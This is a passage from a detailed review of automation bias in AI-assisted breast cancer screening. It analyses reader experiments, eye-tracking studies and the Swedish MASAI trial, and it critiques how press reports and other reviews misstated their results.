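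The experiment also used an unusually high proportion of wrong suggestions, 30% in the last 40 mammograms. In ordinary screening, the commercial system that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used would be wrong about 4% of the time. Among women who have cancer, though, its error rate is close to 30%.

So many errors may have made readers either more or less likely to follow each one. Frequent errors give people more chances to notice that something is wrong. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias: people who have seen software make even minor errors start to avoid it. The ten correct suggestions at the start made an early loss of trust less likely. In a clinic, where errors are rarer, automation complacency might lead a radiologist to follow a wrong suggestion more readily,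 but a real patient might make the radiologist more careful. The experiment therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit for the harm in ordinary screening.

### Accuracy did not fall from 80% to 20%

RSNA's press release for the study, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), reported that inexperienced readers were nearly 80% accurate when the AI's suggestions were right and that their accuracy "fell to less than 20%" when the suggestions were wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), an experiment on how AI agents respond to false advice, repeats that correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, as does Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

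In the experiment, inexperienced readers chose the correct category for about 80% of the mammograms with right AI suggestions and about 20% of the mammograms with wrong ones. It would be misleading to say that their accuracy "fell" from 80% to 20%, because the two figures come from different mammograms and the 80% was not their unaided score.

Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, goes further, stating that accuracy collapsed "despite the underlying images being identical". If that were true, D would be zero and the experiment would be much stronger. Elnaeem also calls the study a randomised experiment with a CAD system, but the AI was simulated and every reader received both right and wrong suggestions. The review also says that readers accepted wrong suggestions more readily when these made a finding look benign. The study's abstract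 does not report this, and its only result by direction of error is for suggestions that were too high.

Sánchez is otherwise cautious about the experiment. The review classes the finding as a "signal", meaning evidence that suggests a hypothesis without establishing it, because it comes from one study with a simulated system, far more errors than in clinical use and no consequences for patients. It concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but that the experiment does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening. This is fair, but Sánchez is too generous in crediting the study with strong internal validity for comparing readers with themselves, because the mammograms differed between the two conditions.

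### Safeguards the experiment did not test

According to RSNA, the researchers proposed showing users how confident the system is in its outputs, teaching them how it produces them, and making users feel accountable for their own decisions. In an accompanying editorial, Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna recommended continuous training, feedback on each radiologist's performance, and transparent, validated software. AuntMinnie reports that he also suggested running AI in the background as a triage system that shows results only where they are likely to help.

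All 27 radiologists worked under the same conditions, so the experiment could not test any of these strategies. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* tells patients that they "can eliminate" the effect of automation bias, but the experiment does not support that claim. Other researchers have since tested some safeguards.

Showing the system's confidence would help only if it were lower when the system was wrong. A wrong category with a 95% probability beside it might be harder to reject than the category alone. Explanations can have the same weakness. The simulated system already displayed a heat map, but there was no comparison group without one, so it is unclear whether the map made readers more critical or more trusting. The experiment did reveal that inexperienced readers greatly overestimated the system's accuracy, and feedback would at least address that problem.

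Conti and colleagues recommend that radiologists judge the images themselves before looking at the AI's output. If software recorded that first judgment, researchers would also have something close to the unaided rating that this experiment lacked.

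## Where radiologists look when the AI is silent or wrong: eye-tracking studies

Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham had the same people read the same mammograms with and without AI, which provided the unaided readings that the Cologne experiment lacked. The group also tracked the readers' eyes, which might distinguish two kinds of disengagement. Readers who miss a cancer because they searched less should never look at it, or should look away sooner, while those who notice it and then defer to the software should look at it much as they would without AI.

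### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker uses cameras to record where on a screen a person is looking. A reader's eyes move across an image in jumps and take in most of the detail during the pauses between jumps, called fixations. Researchers count the fixations, time them and map where they fall. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung images, lists other common measures, such as how soon a reader first looks at a region, how long they look at it in total and how often they return to it. Coverage is the share of the breast that lies close to at least one fixation.

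These studies all measure eye movements, which are an imperfect guide to attention. A reader can look straight at a cancer and not recognise it, or notice a distortion in their peripheral vision.

### Ten readers and 60 mammograms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) summarises the Nottingham experiment, which the group published in full in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the mammograms of 60 women, 40 of whom had cancer. They first read them unaided, and six weeks later read them again with a commercial AI system from Lunit, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The AI marked 26 of the cancers, missed 14, and placed false marks on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

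| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity, 14 healthy women with false marks | 21% | 39% |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Length of a fixation, healthy women with false marks | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

The percentages are medians. Out of 14 cancers, 71% is ten and 39% is five or six, so the typical reader found four or five fewer with the AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for this drop. If the AI made no difference, each reader would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and the chance that all ten changed in the same direction would be 2 in 1,024, or about 0.002. The researchers' test cannot give a lower p-value with ten readers, so it seems that all ten did worse.

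The 32-percentage-point loss is larger than the 25-point gap in the 2004 London experiment and, unlike that gap, cannot be due to differences between two groups of readers. Long experience did not protect these readers, although it seemed to in Cologne.

The loss depends on which cancers the researchers chose, though. AI can only make readers miss cancers that they would have found unaided, and these readers, unaided, found 71% of the cancers the AI missed. In the British CAD trial, unaided readers found only 43% of the cancers that CAD had failed to mark. If current AI systems mostly miss cancers that people also find hard to see, the potential loss in a clinic is smaller.

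AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers. The group's abstract attributes them to the false marks, and so does a passage from the paper that Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. According to that passage, correct AI output did not change how readers fixated.

### Fewer recalls of healthy women too

Readers recalled 79% of the healthy women with false marks when reading without the AI, and 61% when reading with it. If they had simply followed the AI, the false marks should have raised that rate. Hall takes the drop as a sign that readers handled false marks well and kept "good specificity", but they still recalled most of the healthy women in this group, even though fewer than without the marks.

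All ten readers used the AI in the second round, so anything else that changed over the six weeks would look like an effect of the AI. For example, they may have recalled women more readily in the first round because the test was unfamiliar. Among healthy women with false marks, the recall rate fell from 79% unaided to 61% with AI, which means the odds of recall were 0.42 times as high. As a rough check, if the odds had fallen by the same factor for the 14 missed cancers, sensitivity would have dropped from 71% to about 51%. A general reluctance to recall anyone could therefore account for about 20 points of the 32-point drop.

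Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the same order of sessions and the same six-week gap, and their readers also became much less willing to recall women in the second session. The British CAD trial randomised the order and found no general drop.

The AI could also have caused the reluctance. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three false AI marks, two scored 35 out of 100 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read unaided, but only two did when they saw the marks. The marks count as false alarms in the experiment, but a reader might take a score of 35 to mean that a spot is probably harmless. In that case, readers were deferring to the AI both when they correctly cleared this woman and when they cleared women whose cancers the AI had missed.

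The 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly provide a test of whether readers had become reluctant to recall women for reasons unrelated to the AI. If they had, they should have recalled fewer of these women too, unless the AI's marks offset that reluctance. A better design would have half the readers start with the AI.

### One fixation fewer

Taib and colleagues think that readers searched less hard when the AI failed to mark the right place, and missed cancers as a result. But the measured change in gaze is very small. In a 30-second reading, a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second means about 13 fixations instead of 14. The total may not have fallen, because two more seconds of reading would make up for the lower rate.

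Suppose readers working unaided looked at 90% of the 14 cancers and recalled the woman in 79% of those cases, which gives the observed sensitivity of 71%. If the AI only made them search less, the 79% would stay the same, and sensitivity would fall to 39% only if they looked at just half of the cancers. If they lost 6% of their fixations at random, they would look at about 84% of the cancers, and sensitivity would be 67%. On these assumptions, the lower fixation rate explains four or five points of the loss.

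But readers may not lose fixations at random. They could shift several fixations from a cancer to a false mark elsewhere without changing the rate, so a small average change cannot rule out a large change in where they searched.

The missed recalls might also explain the lower rate. A reader who suspects cancer goes back to the spot, compares it with the other view and decides where to mark it, which may add fixations. A reader who sees the same spot but dismisses it because there is no prompt does less of this. Deferring to the AI could therefore reduce fixations even if the reader's initial search was as thorough as ever.

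The shorter fixations on mammograms with false marks in the Nottingham experiment are even harder to interpret. They could mean that readers were careless, that a low score made the decision easier, or that readers were seeing the mammogram for the second time. In *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty*, Jiang, Trieu and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 people reading 60 mammograms. Fixations were shortest on mammograms that were easy for both radiologists and an AI model, and longest on those that were difficult for both.

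The p-value of 0.001 also overstates the strength of the evidence for this change. That value is below the minimum possible for ten pairs, so the researchers must have compared something more numerous than readers, probably individual readings. Readings by the same ten people are not independent.

### Less of the breast, more time on the cancer

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), the Dutch researchers Gommers, Verboom and colleagues measured where 12 screening radiologists looked as they read 150 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer. The radiologists came from ten institutions and had a median of 12 years' experience. The software was Transpara, a commercial system that scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100.

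| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time until the first look at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. The changes in AUC, coverage and time spent looking at the cancer were statistically significant. The other changes were not, although the change in sensitivity was close (p = 0.06). Radiologists recalled women with cancer in 785 of 900 readings with AI and 735 of 900 without it.

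Coverage, which measures area, fell by about a seventh. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, describes this as less time on the rest of the breast, but reading time minus the time spent looking at the cancer was about 25 seconds in both conditions. This comparison is rough because the reading times include mammograms from healthy women, but it suggests that radiologists spent as long away from the cancer as before and covered less of the breast in that time. They may have spent some of it looking at the AI's display.

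Correct AI output did not change fixations in the Nottingham study, but AI support clearly changed the search in the Dutch study. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. If a radiologist moves three fixations from healthy tissue to a cancer, coverage falls and time spent on the cancer rises, but the number of fixations per second stays the same.

The software showed radiologists a category for the whole examination, and its marks appeared only when they clicked a button. Gommers and colleagues suggest that readers first searched as usual, with the category in mind, and concentrated on the marked regions only after clicking. That would explain why they did not look at the cancer any sooner with the AI.

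### Did readers see the cancers they missed?

Even without AI, the radiologists in the Dutch study looked closely at only a ninth of the breast. Gommers and colleagues counted an area as closely viewed if it was within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, which is about 2.6 cm on a screen 60 cm away. The radiologists still recalled 82% of the women with cancer, and they first looked at the cancer after 3.4 seconds on average. Evidently, something catches experienced readers' attention early, and they spend much of the remaining time examining it and checking elsewhere rather than scanning the breast strip by strip.

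If the Nottingham readers worked the same way, most of them would have looked at a visible cancer before they could have cut their search short. That makes deferring the likelier explanation for much of the loss. The London researchers also saw CAD users give the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall a woman, which supports the same explanation.

However, this argument is incomplete because the 3.4 seconds is an average over cancers that were mostly easy enough for readers to find, and it cannot include a cancer that a reader never looked at. Readers may take longer to find the cancers that AI misses, or may recognise them only after comparing several images. A shorter search would do the most harm in those cases.

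The Nottingham group's recordings could help show whether readers searched less or deferred to the AI. Ten readers judged 14 missed cancers, making 140 readings in each round. If few changes went the other way, in roughly 45 of these the reader found the cancer unaided and then missed it with AI. For those readings, researchers could compare how long the reader looked at the cancer in each round. If most never looked at it in the second round, they were searching less. If they looked at it for as long as before and then cleared the woman, deferring is more likely. A much shorter look would be ambiguous, since the reader could have dismissed the spot quickly or failed to recognise it.

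Researchers could resolve some of the ambiguous cases by asking readers who call a mammogram clear to point to its most suspicious spot and rate how suspicious it is. A reader who had noticed the cancer but deferred to the software could usually point to it. The question might make readers search harder, so it would be best to ask it after only some readings, without warning.

Another approach is to change when readers see the AI's output. If they still miss the same cancers when the output appears only after they finish searching, a shorter search cannot fully explain the misses. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers and her colleagues are again using eye tracking, this time to compare output shown as soon as the examination opens with output shown only on request.

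### When looking less is efficient

Gommers and colleagues call the narrower search more efficient. Their radiologists did not read faster, but they used the time better. A reader with half a minute per woman has to choose where to look longer. If the software marks nearly every cancer, an extra second is usually more likely to change the reader's decision when spent on a marked spot than on unmarked tissue.

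The same habit is harmful when the cancer lies in the unmarked tissue. AuntMinnie shows one radiologist's fixations on the mammogram of a healthy 72-year-old woman whom the AI had classed as low risk. The fixations covered 12.3% of the breast unaided and 9.2% with AI, and the radiologist correctly cleared her both times. The reduced search did no harm because she had no cancer. If the AI had missed a faint cancer, the radiologist would have seen the same low-risk category and had the same reason to stop early.

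At the miss rate Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found, the software fails to mark a cancer in only about two women per 1,000. For everyone else, a reader loses little by searching the unmarked tissue less, so daily experience reinforces the narrower search.

Average sensitivity can rise even when radiologists miss more of the cancers that the software fails to mark. Suppose that the AI in the Dutch study had failed to mark four of the 75 cancers, and that the 12 radiologists' sensitivity on those four had fallen by 32 percentage points, as the Nottingham readers' did. They would have missed the cancer in about 15 more of their 48 readings of those four cases. The net gain of 50 correct recalls would then consist of 65 gained on the other 71 cancers and 15 lost on those four, and average sensitivity would still have risen by more than five points.

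In an editorial on the Dutch study, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School pointed out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it, and that they could have trusted it more. He is right about those 150 mammograms, but trusting the AI more would have made readers do worse on the 14 cancers it missed in Nottingham. The two studies used different products and differently chosen cases, and a reader can't tell from the screen whether trusting the AI more would help or hurt.

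Wolfe also questioned whether the results would hold where cancer is rare. He said that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, compared with 50% in the Dutch test, and that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the Nottingham set, two-thirds of the women had cancer. Readers in a clinic might search less than the readers in either study, with or without AI, so we cannot use these studies to estimate the size of the loss in routine screening.

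Reading speed is also an unreliable warning. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* advises trainees to notice when they are reading faster, because automation bias is "invisible from the inside". But the radiologists in the Dutch study covered less of the breast while reading no faster. In Nottingham, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more, although mammograms with many prompts may contain more to check.

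### Checking the software and its users

Taib and colleagues want manufacturers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false prompts. They add that this should not increase the total number of prompts, because more prompts were associated with longer reading times. A better algorithm could achieve both, but lowering the threshold would catch more cancers only by adding prompts.

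In an editorial published with the Nottingham study in *Radiology*, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna noted that experienced readers coped with the false marks but not with the missed cancers. She warned that radiologists who are used to a system that works well may not notice if its performance declines after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She proposed that each institution regularly test its system on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients. She also called for research into how automation bias arises and for particular care in training young radiologists.

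Regular testing would show whether the software had begun to miss more cancers, but not how many of those cancers the readers would still find. In the other editorial, Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston argued that researchers should evaluate the complete diagnostic system instead of the algorithm alone. They called for studies in a range of clinics as radiologists become more experienced with AI. The Nottingham readers had used AI very little, and with more practice they might become better at catching its errors or more complacent about them.

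## The Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was designed to test whether a screening programme that adopts AI finds more cancers overall. Reader tests full of AI errors can't show this, though they can show that radiologists miss more cancers when the software fails to mark them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

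The results appeared in three papers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) checked that the new procedure was not missing large numbers of cancers after 80,000 women had been screened. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted the cancers and readings for the whole trial. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers after two years. Jessie Gommers also led the Dutch eye-tracking study, which used the same product, Transpara.

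### What the radiologists saw, and when

A computer assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second could see the first one's verdict. Either could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

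In the AI group, Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists saw the score in the worklist before they began reading and on the screen while they read.

Radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram before switching on the software's marks, which showed suspicious spots with a score for each. The researchers restricted marks to examinations scored 8 or more to limit distraction and false alarms. The software also flagged the most suspicious examinations, about 1% of the total, as "extra high risk", and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

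With this order, the score can influence the reader's search but the marks cannot. A radiologist who opens an examination scored 2 knows that the software rated it low-risk and that nobody else will read it. Lång and colleagues intended this influence and write that they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk women.

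### Fewer readings and more cancers

The final analysis covers all but 19 of the women:

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings than the control group, including those at consensus meetings. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimated that at 50 examinations an hour, one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less to read the examinations of the first 40,000 women in the AI group than those of the 40,000 in the control group. The rate of referral to consensus meetings was about the same in both groups, although they had worried that radiologists reading alone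 would refer more cases.

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its size is uncertain. The number of false alarms was almost the same in both groups. In the first American study of CAD in routine use, by contrast, there were about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women with CAD.

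Using a single reader for most women probably meant missing a few cancers. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, used AI to score the mammograms of women whose cancers had already been found by double reading without AI. Of the 69 screen-detected cancers that scored below 10, 21 had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists. A single reader would have missed about half of those 21, or 15% of the 69. In the first 40,000 women of MASAI's AI group, single readers found 36 cancers, so on the Norwegian figures a second reader might have found about six more, a loss clearly smaller than the gains elsewhere.

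### Non-inferiority and the "12% reduction"

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Because AI-supported screening takes less work, a programme might adopt it even if it were only as good as double reading. The researchers therefore designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

The trial's non-inferiority margin was 20%, so AI-supported screening would pass if the trial could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times that of double reading. With 93 interval cancers in the control group, that allows about 19 more in the AI group. The margin is a judgment about how many extra missed cancers would be acceptable in exchange for less work, and others might reasonably choose a stricter one.

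The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below the trial's margin of 1.2, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading on this measure.

A ratio of 0.88 means a 12% reduction, and many reports treated that reduction as established. The cancer news site ecancer wrote that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, reports the same 12% reduction, though the headline suggests an increase. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* presents the reduction as fact and adds that AI has now been shown to improve patients' outcomes.

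The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers. The interval from 0.65 to 1.18 includes 1, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives an absolute decrease of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.70. That range runs from 70 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women screened to 28 more.

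The difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. If both methods were equally good, each of the 175 interval cancers would be about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 93 to 82 would occur about 45% of the time. This is close to the published p-value of 0.41.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the 12% reduction as "nonsignificant in the noninferiority design". The researchers had also planned to test for superiority, so the design did not prevent a proper test. The trial was too small to detect an effect of this size. By a rough calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12% would need more than a million women, about 11 times as many as MASAI had.

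### Why sensitivity rose more than interval cancers fell

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), which can happen without a significant fall in interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when radiologists find extra cancers, even if those cancers would not have surfaced within two years.

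Most of the rise in sensitivity came from detecting more cancers at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4% (338 out of 431), which accounts for 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points.

The AI group had more diagnosed cancers in total than the control group (420 against 355), so ecancer's wording is wrong. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, so some of the extra 65 must be cancers that went undiagnosed in the control group. Many of these would probably have been found at the next screen, in which case AI led to an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and chance may explain part of the difference.

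Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers mattered. Screening found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group than in the control group, mostly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. It also found 23 more cancers still confined to the ducts or lobules, but no increase in low-grade DCIS. Sixteen women in the AI group had triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, which leaves more room for overdiagnosis than the DCIS figures alone suggest.

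The interval cancers in the AI group looked less dangerous. Thirty-eight were larger than 2 cm or otherwise advanced in the breast, compared with 48 in the control group, and 43 were of faster-growing types, compared with 59. Gommers and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, and the numbers are small, but they give no sign that AI-supported screening found more harmless cancers while missing more dangerous ones.

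### How a low score could hide missed cancers

MASAI compared two whole pathways, so its result combines the effects of every difference between them. The AI group had fewer second readings, and its radiologists saw risk scores and marks and were given a special instruction for the most suspicious cases. The same result could arise if radiologists missed more of the cancers that the software scored low but found many more of those it scored high.

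Lång and colleagues split the cancers found in the first 40,000 women of the AI group by score:

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Women read per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Three-quarters of the women had a score of 7 or less, and radiologists found six cancers among them. The number that radiologists missed in this group is unknown because the trial's final abstract does not split the interval cancers by score, so it is unclear whether finding six is a good result.

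The Norwegian records allow a rough comparison. In Koch and colleagues' study, a similar share of healthy women, 73%, had scores from 1 to 7. So did 26 (2.7%) of the 949 cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found without AI. The same percentage of the 203 cancers in MASAI's control group at the first analysis would be five or six. The AI group's six is therefore about what one would expect if the low scores had not affected the radiologists.

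This is mildly reassuring, but six cases are too few to rule out a substantial loss. A count of six is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about two to 13. Some of the six women may also have been recalled because they had reported a lump, since symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women scored below 10.

The trial's overall result would hardly have changed even if radiologists had cleared every low-risk woman, those scored 1 to 7, without looking at her mammograms. Based on the Norwegian proportions, they would have missed about seven of the 262 cancers that double reading found, whereas the AI group was ahead by 76. If all seven had later appeared as interval cancers, they would still have been well within the margin of 19. MASAI can therefore show that a pathway works overall, but it reveals almost nothing about how carefully radiologists search mammograms that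 the software scores as low-risk.

By the same calculation, this kind of disengagement could have done only limited harm. Readers in the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment found most of the cancers that AI had missed when they read unaided, and 32 percentage points fewer when they used AI. The Norwegian radiologists, reading without AI, found only 26 of 135 cancers with scores from 1 to 7, and the other 109 became interval cancers. Disengagement could therefore have added few missed cancers in this group. The calculation leaves out women whose high score came from a harmless spot while their cancer went unmarked elsewhere in the breast.

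Lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram, was the only main type that radiologists found less often in the AI group, with 31 cases against 40. The difference could easily be chance, though it might mean that radiologists using AI missed some lobular cancers. Hernström and colleagues point out that earlier data did not show lower AI scores for these cancers.

Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms, which lets them examine the question directly. Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, those with scores from 1 to 7 should have much the same cancers in both groups. If radiologists found clearly more of these cancers in the control group, the low scores or the lack of a second reader in the AI group would explain the difference. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier mammogram.

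### Suspicious scores that radiologists overruled

Across the whole trial, the software flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists had been instructed to recall all of these women except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9%. Among the first 490 flagged examinations, they recalled 189 women, of whom 136 had cancer. They also recalled women without an alarm, and about half of all recalls in the first analysis were of women scored below 10.

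Radiologists therefore did not simply follow the software. Lång and colleagues infer from the unchanged false-positive rate that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias. But that rate reflects only errors of commission. A radiologist who trusts a wrongly low score misses a cancer, and may even raise fewer false alarms.

Radiologists can also miss cancers by overruling the software. They cleared about 400 women whom it had flagged as extra high risk, and the published figures do not show how many of these women later had an interval cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave 45% of interval cancers in Norwegian data the top score of 10. At that rate, 37 of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group would have had the top score. The real number may be lower, because radiologists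 in MASAI, unlike those in Norway, saw the scores and could use them to catch some of these cancers. Still, more women may have had an interval cancer after radiologists dismissed a high score than after they trusted a low one.

The AI group's advantage in detecting cancers may have grown during the trial. It had found 20% more cancers than the control group in the first analysis and 29% more by the end. Subtracting the earlier counts, which were preliminary, leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 26,000 women, a difference of nearly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the system and perhaps trusting it more as they saw its flags confirmed. A rough test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for the change, so it may be due to chance. If trust did grow, it would have helped radiologists detect cancers that the software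 flagged, but could have made them less careful with those it scored low.

### Expecting cancer, or expecting none

Sorting mammograms by risk changes how often a radiologist expects to see cancer. Screening found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, compared with about one in 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7. A radiologist might take a year to read 5,000 women's mammograms.

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much this should matter. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. The odds of cancer are then 20 times what they were before:

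odds after seeing the shadow = 20 × odds before

At the cancer rates found in MASAI, a woman with the shadow would have about an 11% chance of cancer if she came from an unsorted list, 61% if she was scored 10, and 0.4% if she was scored 1 to 7. A radiologist could sensibly recall the woman scored 10 and clear the woman scored 1 to 7 on the same evidence. The calculation assumes that the shadow is equally informative at every score. That may be wrong, because the software scored the same image and may have given a low score only because it missed the shadow.

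In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, half of the 758 women had cancer, so it tested what happens when radiologists come to expect more of it. The table compares their final decisions, without and with AI, to the original screening decisions and to the AI alone:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
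| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

When the study radiologists read with AI, both figures moved towards those of the AI alone. They missed 39 cancers they had previously found and detected 16 they had previously missed, a net loss of 23, but cleared 71 more healthy women.

With AI, the radiologists found 15 fewer invasive cancers of up to 15 mm and six fewer larger ones. They were more likely to drop a suspicion of distortion than one of calcifications, and about three-quarters of the women whose suspected distortions they dropped were healthy. Because all the readings with AI came second, some of this change might have happened without AI.

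Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In one, the software shifts the reader's threshold for recall, producing more errors of one type and fewer of the other. In the other, the reader copies the software's mistakes and makes more errors of both types. They think a programme could exploit the first kind by having radiologists recall more readily among high-risk women and less readily among low-risk women. MASAI's design relied on this idea.

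They also expect radiologists to become less sensitive when reading a low-risk list, but their experiment did not include one. The experiment's figures also cannot predict the size of the shift in MASAI, where screening found cancer in about 7% of the women in the high-risk list, compared with 50% in the experiment.

### One centre, one product and one round

Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit in Malmö read all the mammograms. Fourteen had more than five years' experience, and beginners could not read alone in the AI group. Less experienced readers might follow wrong AI scores more often, as they did in Cologne, or raise more false alarms.

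The radiologists also kept practising without AI. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so about half their sessions were unaided. Radiologists in a programme that used AI for everyone would lose that practice. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could encourage over-reliance and make harmful automation bias more likely over time.

The programme recalled about 2% of women, compared with more than 8% in American practice. Where radiologists recall many more women, AI might mainly reduce false alarms or add to them, and we can't predict which from MASAI's results.

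The trial used one make of mammography machine and one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, while the share for interval cancers was practically unchanged at 44.5%. The improvement was therefore limited to flagging cancers that radiologists already find, rather than those they miss.

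MASAI's results also cover only one round of screening, and the 29% gain may shrink in later rounds, as any gain from CAD could. Lång's team plans to follow the women through the next round. If AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round, particularly advanced ones. If many of the extra cancers would never have caused trouble, finding them will do little to reduce the number found later.

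## AI as a separate reader or a late check: Swedish, German and British programmes

Radiologists in the Swedish randomised trial MASAI saw the software's score before they opened a mammogram. A programme can instead hide the output until a radiologist has reached a verdict, so that a low score or a missing prompt can't affect the search. But the radiologist still knows the software is in use, and somebody eventually has to look at its output. A Stockholm hospital, a group of German screening units and the British programme have each arranged this differently.

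### Three independent readers in Stockholm

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women screened at one hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, without knowing each other's verdict. An AI system from Lunit, whose software the Nottingham group later used, served as a third reader, and neither radiologist saw its result. If any of the three flagged the examination, a panel of two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The panel saw the AI's score and its outline of any suspicious spot.

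Since all three readers judged every woman, the researchers could estimate the results of other combinations by ignoring the flags of whichever reader they left out:

| Readers counted | Sent to the panel | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
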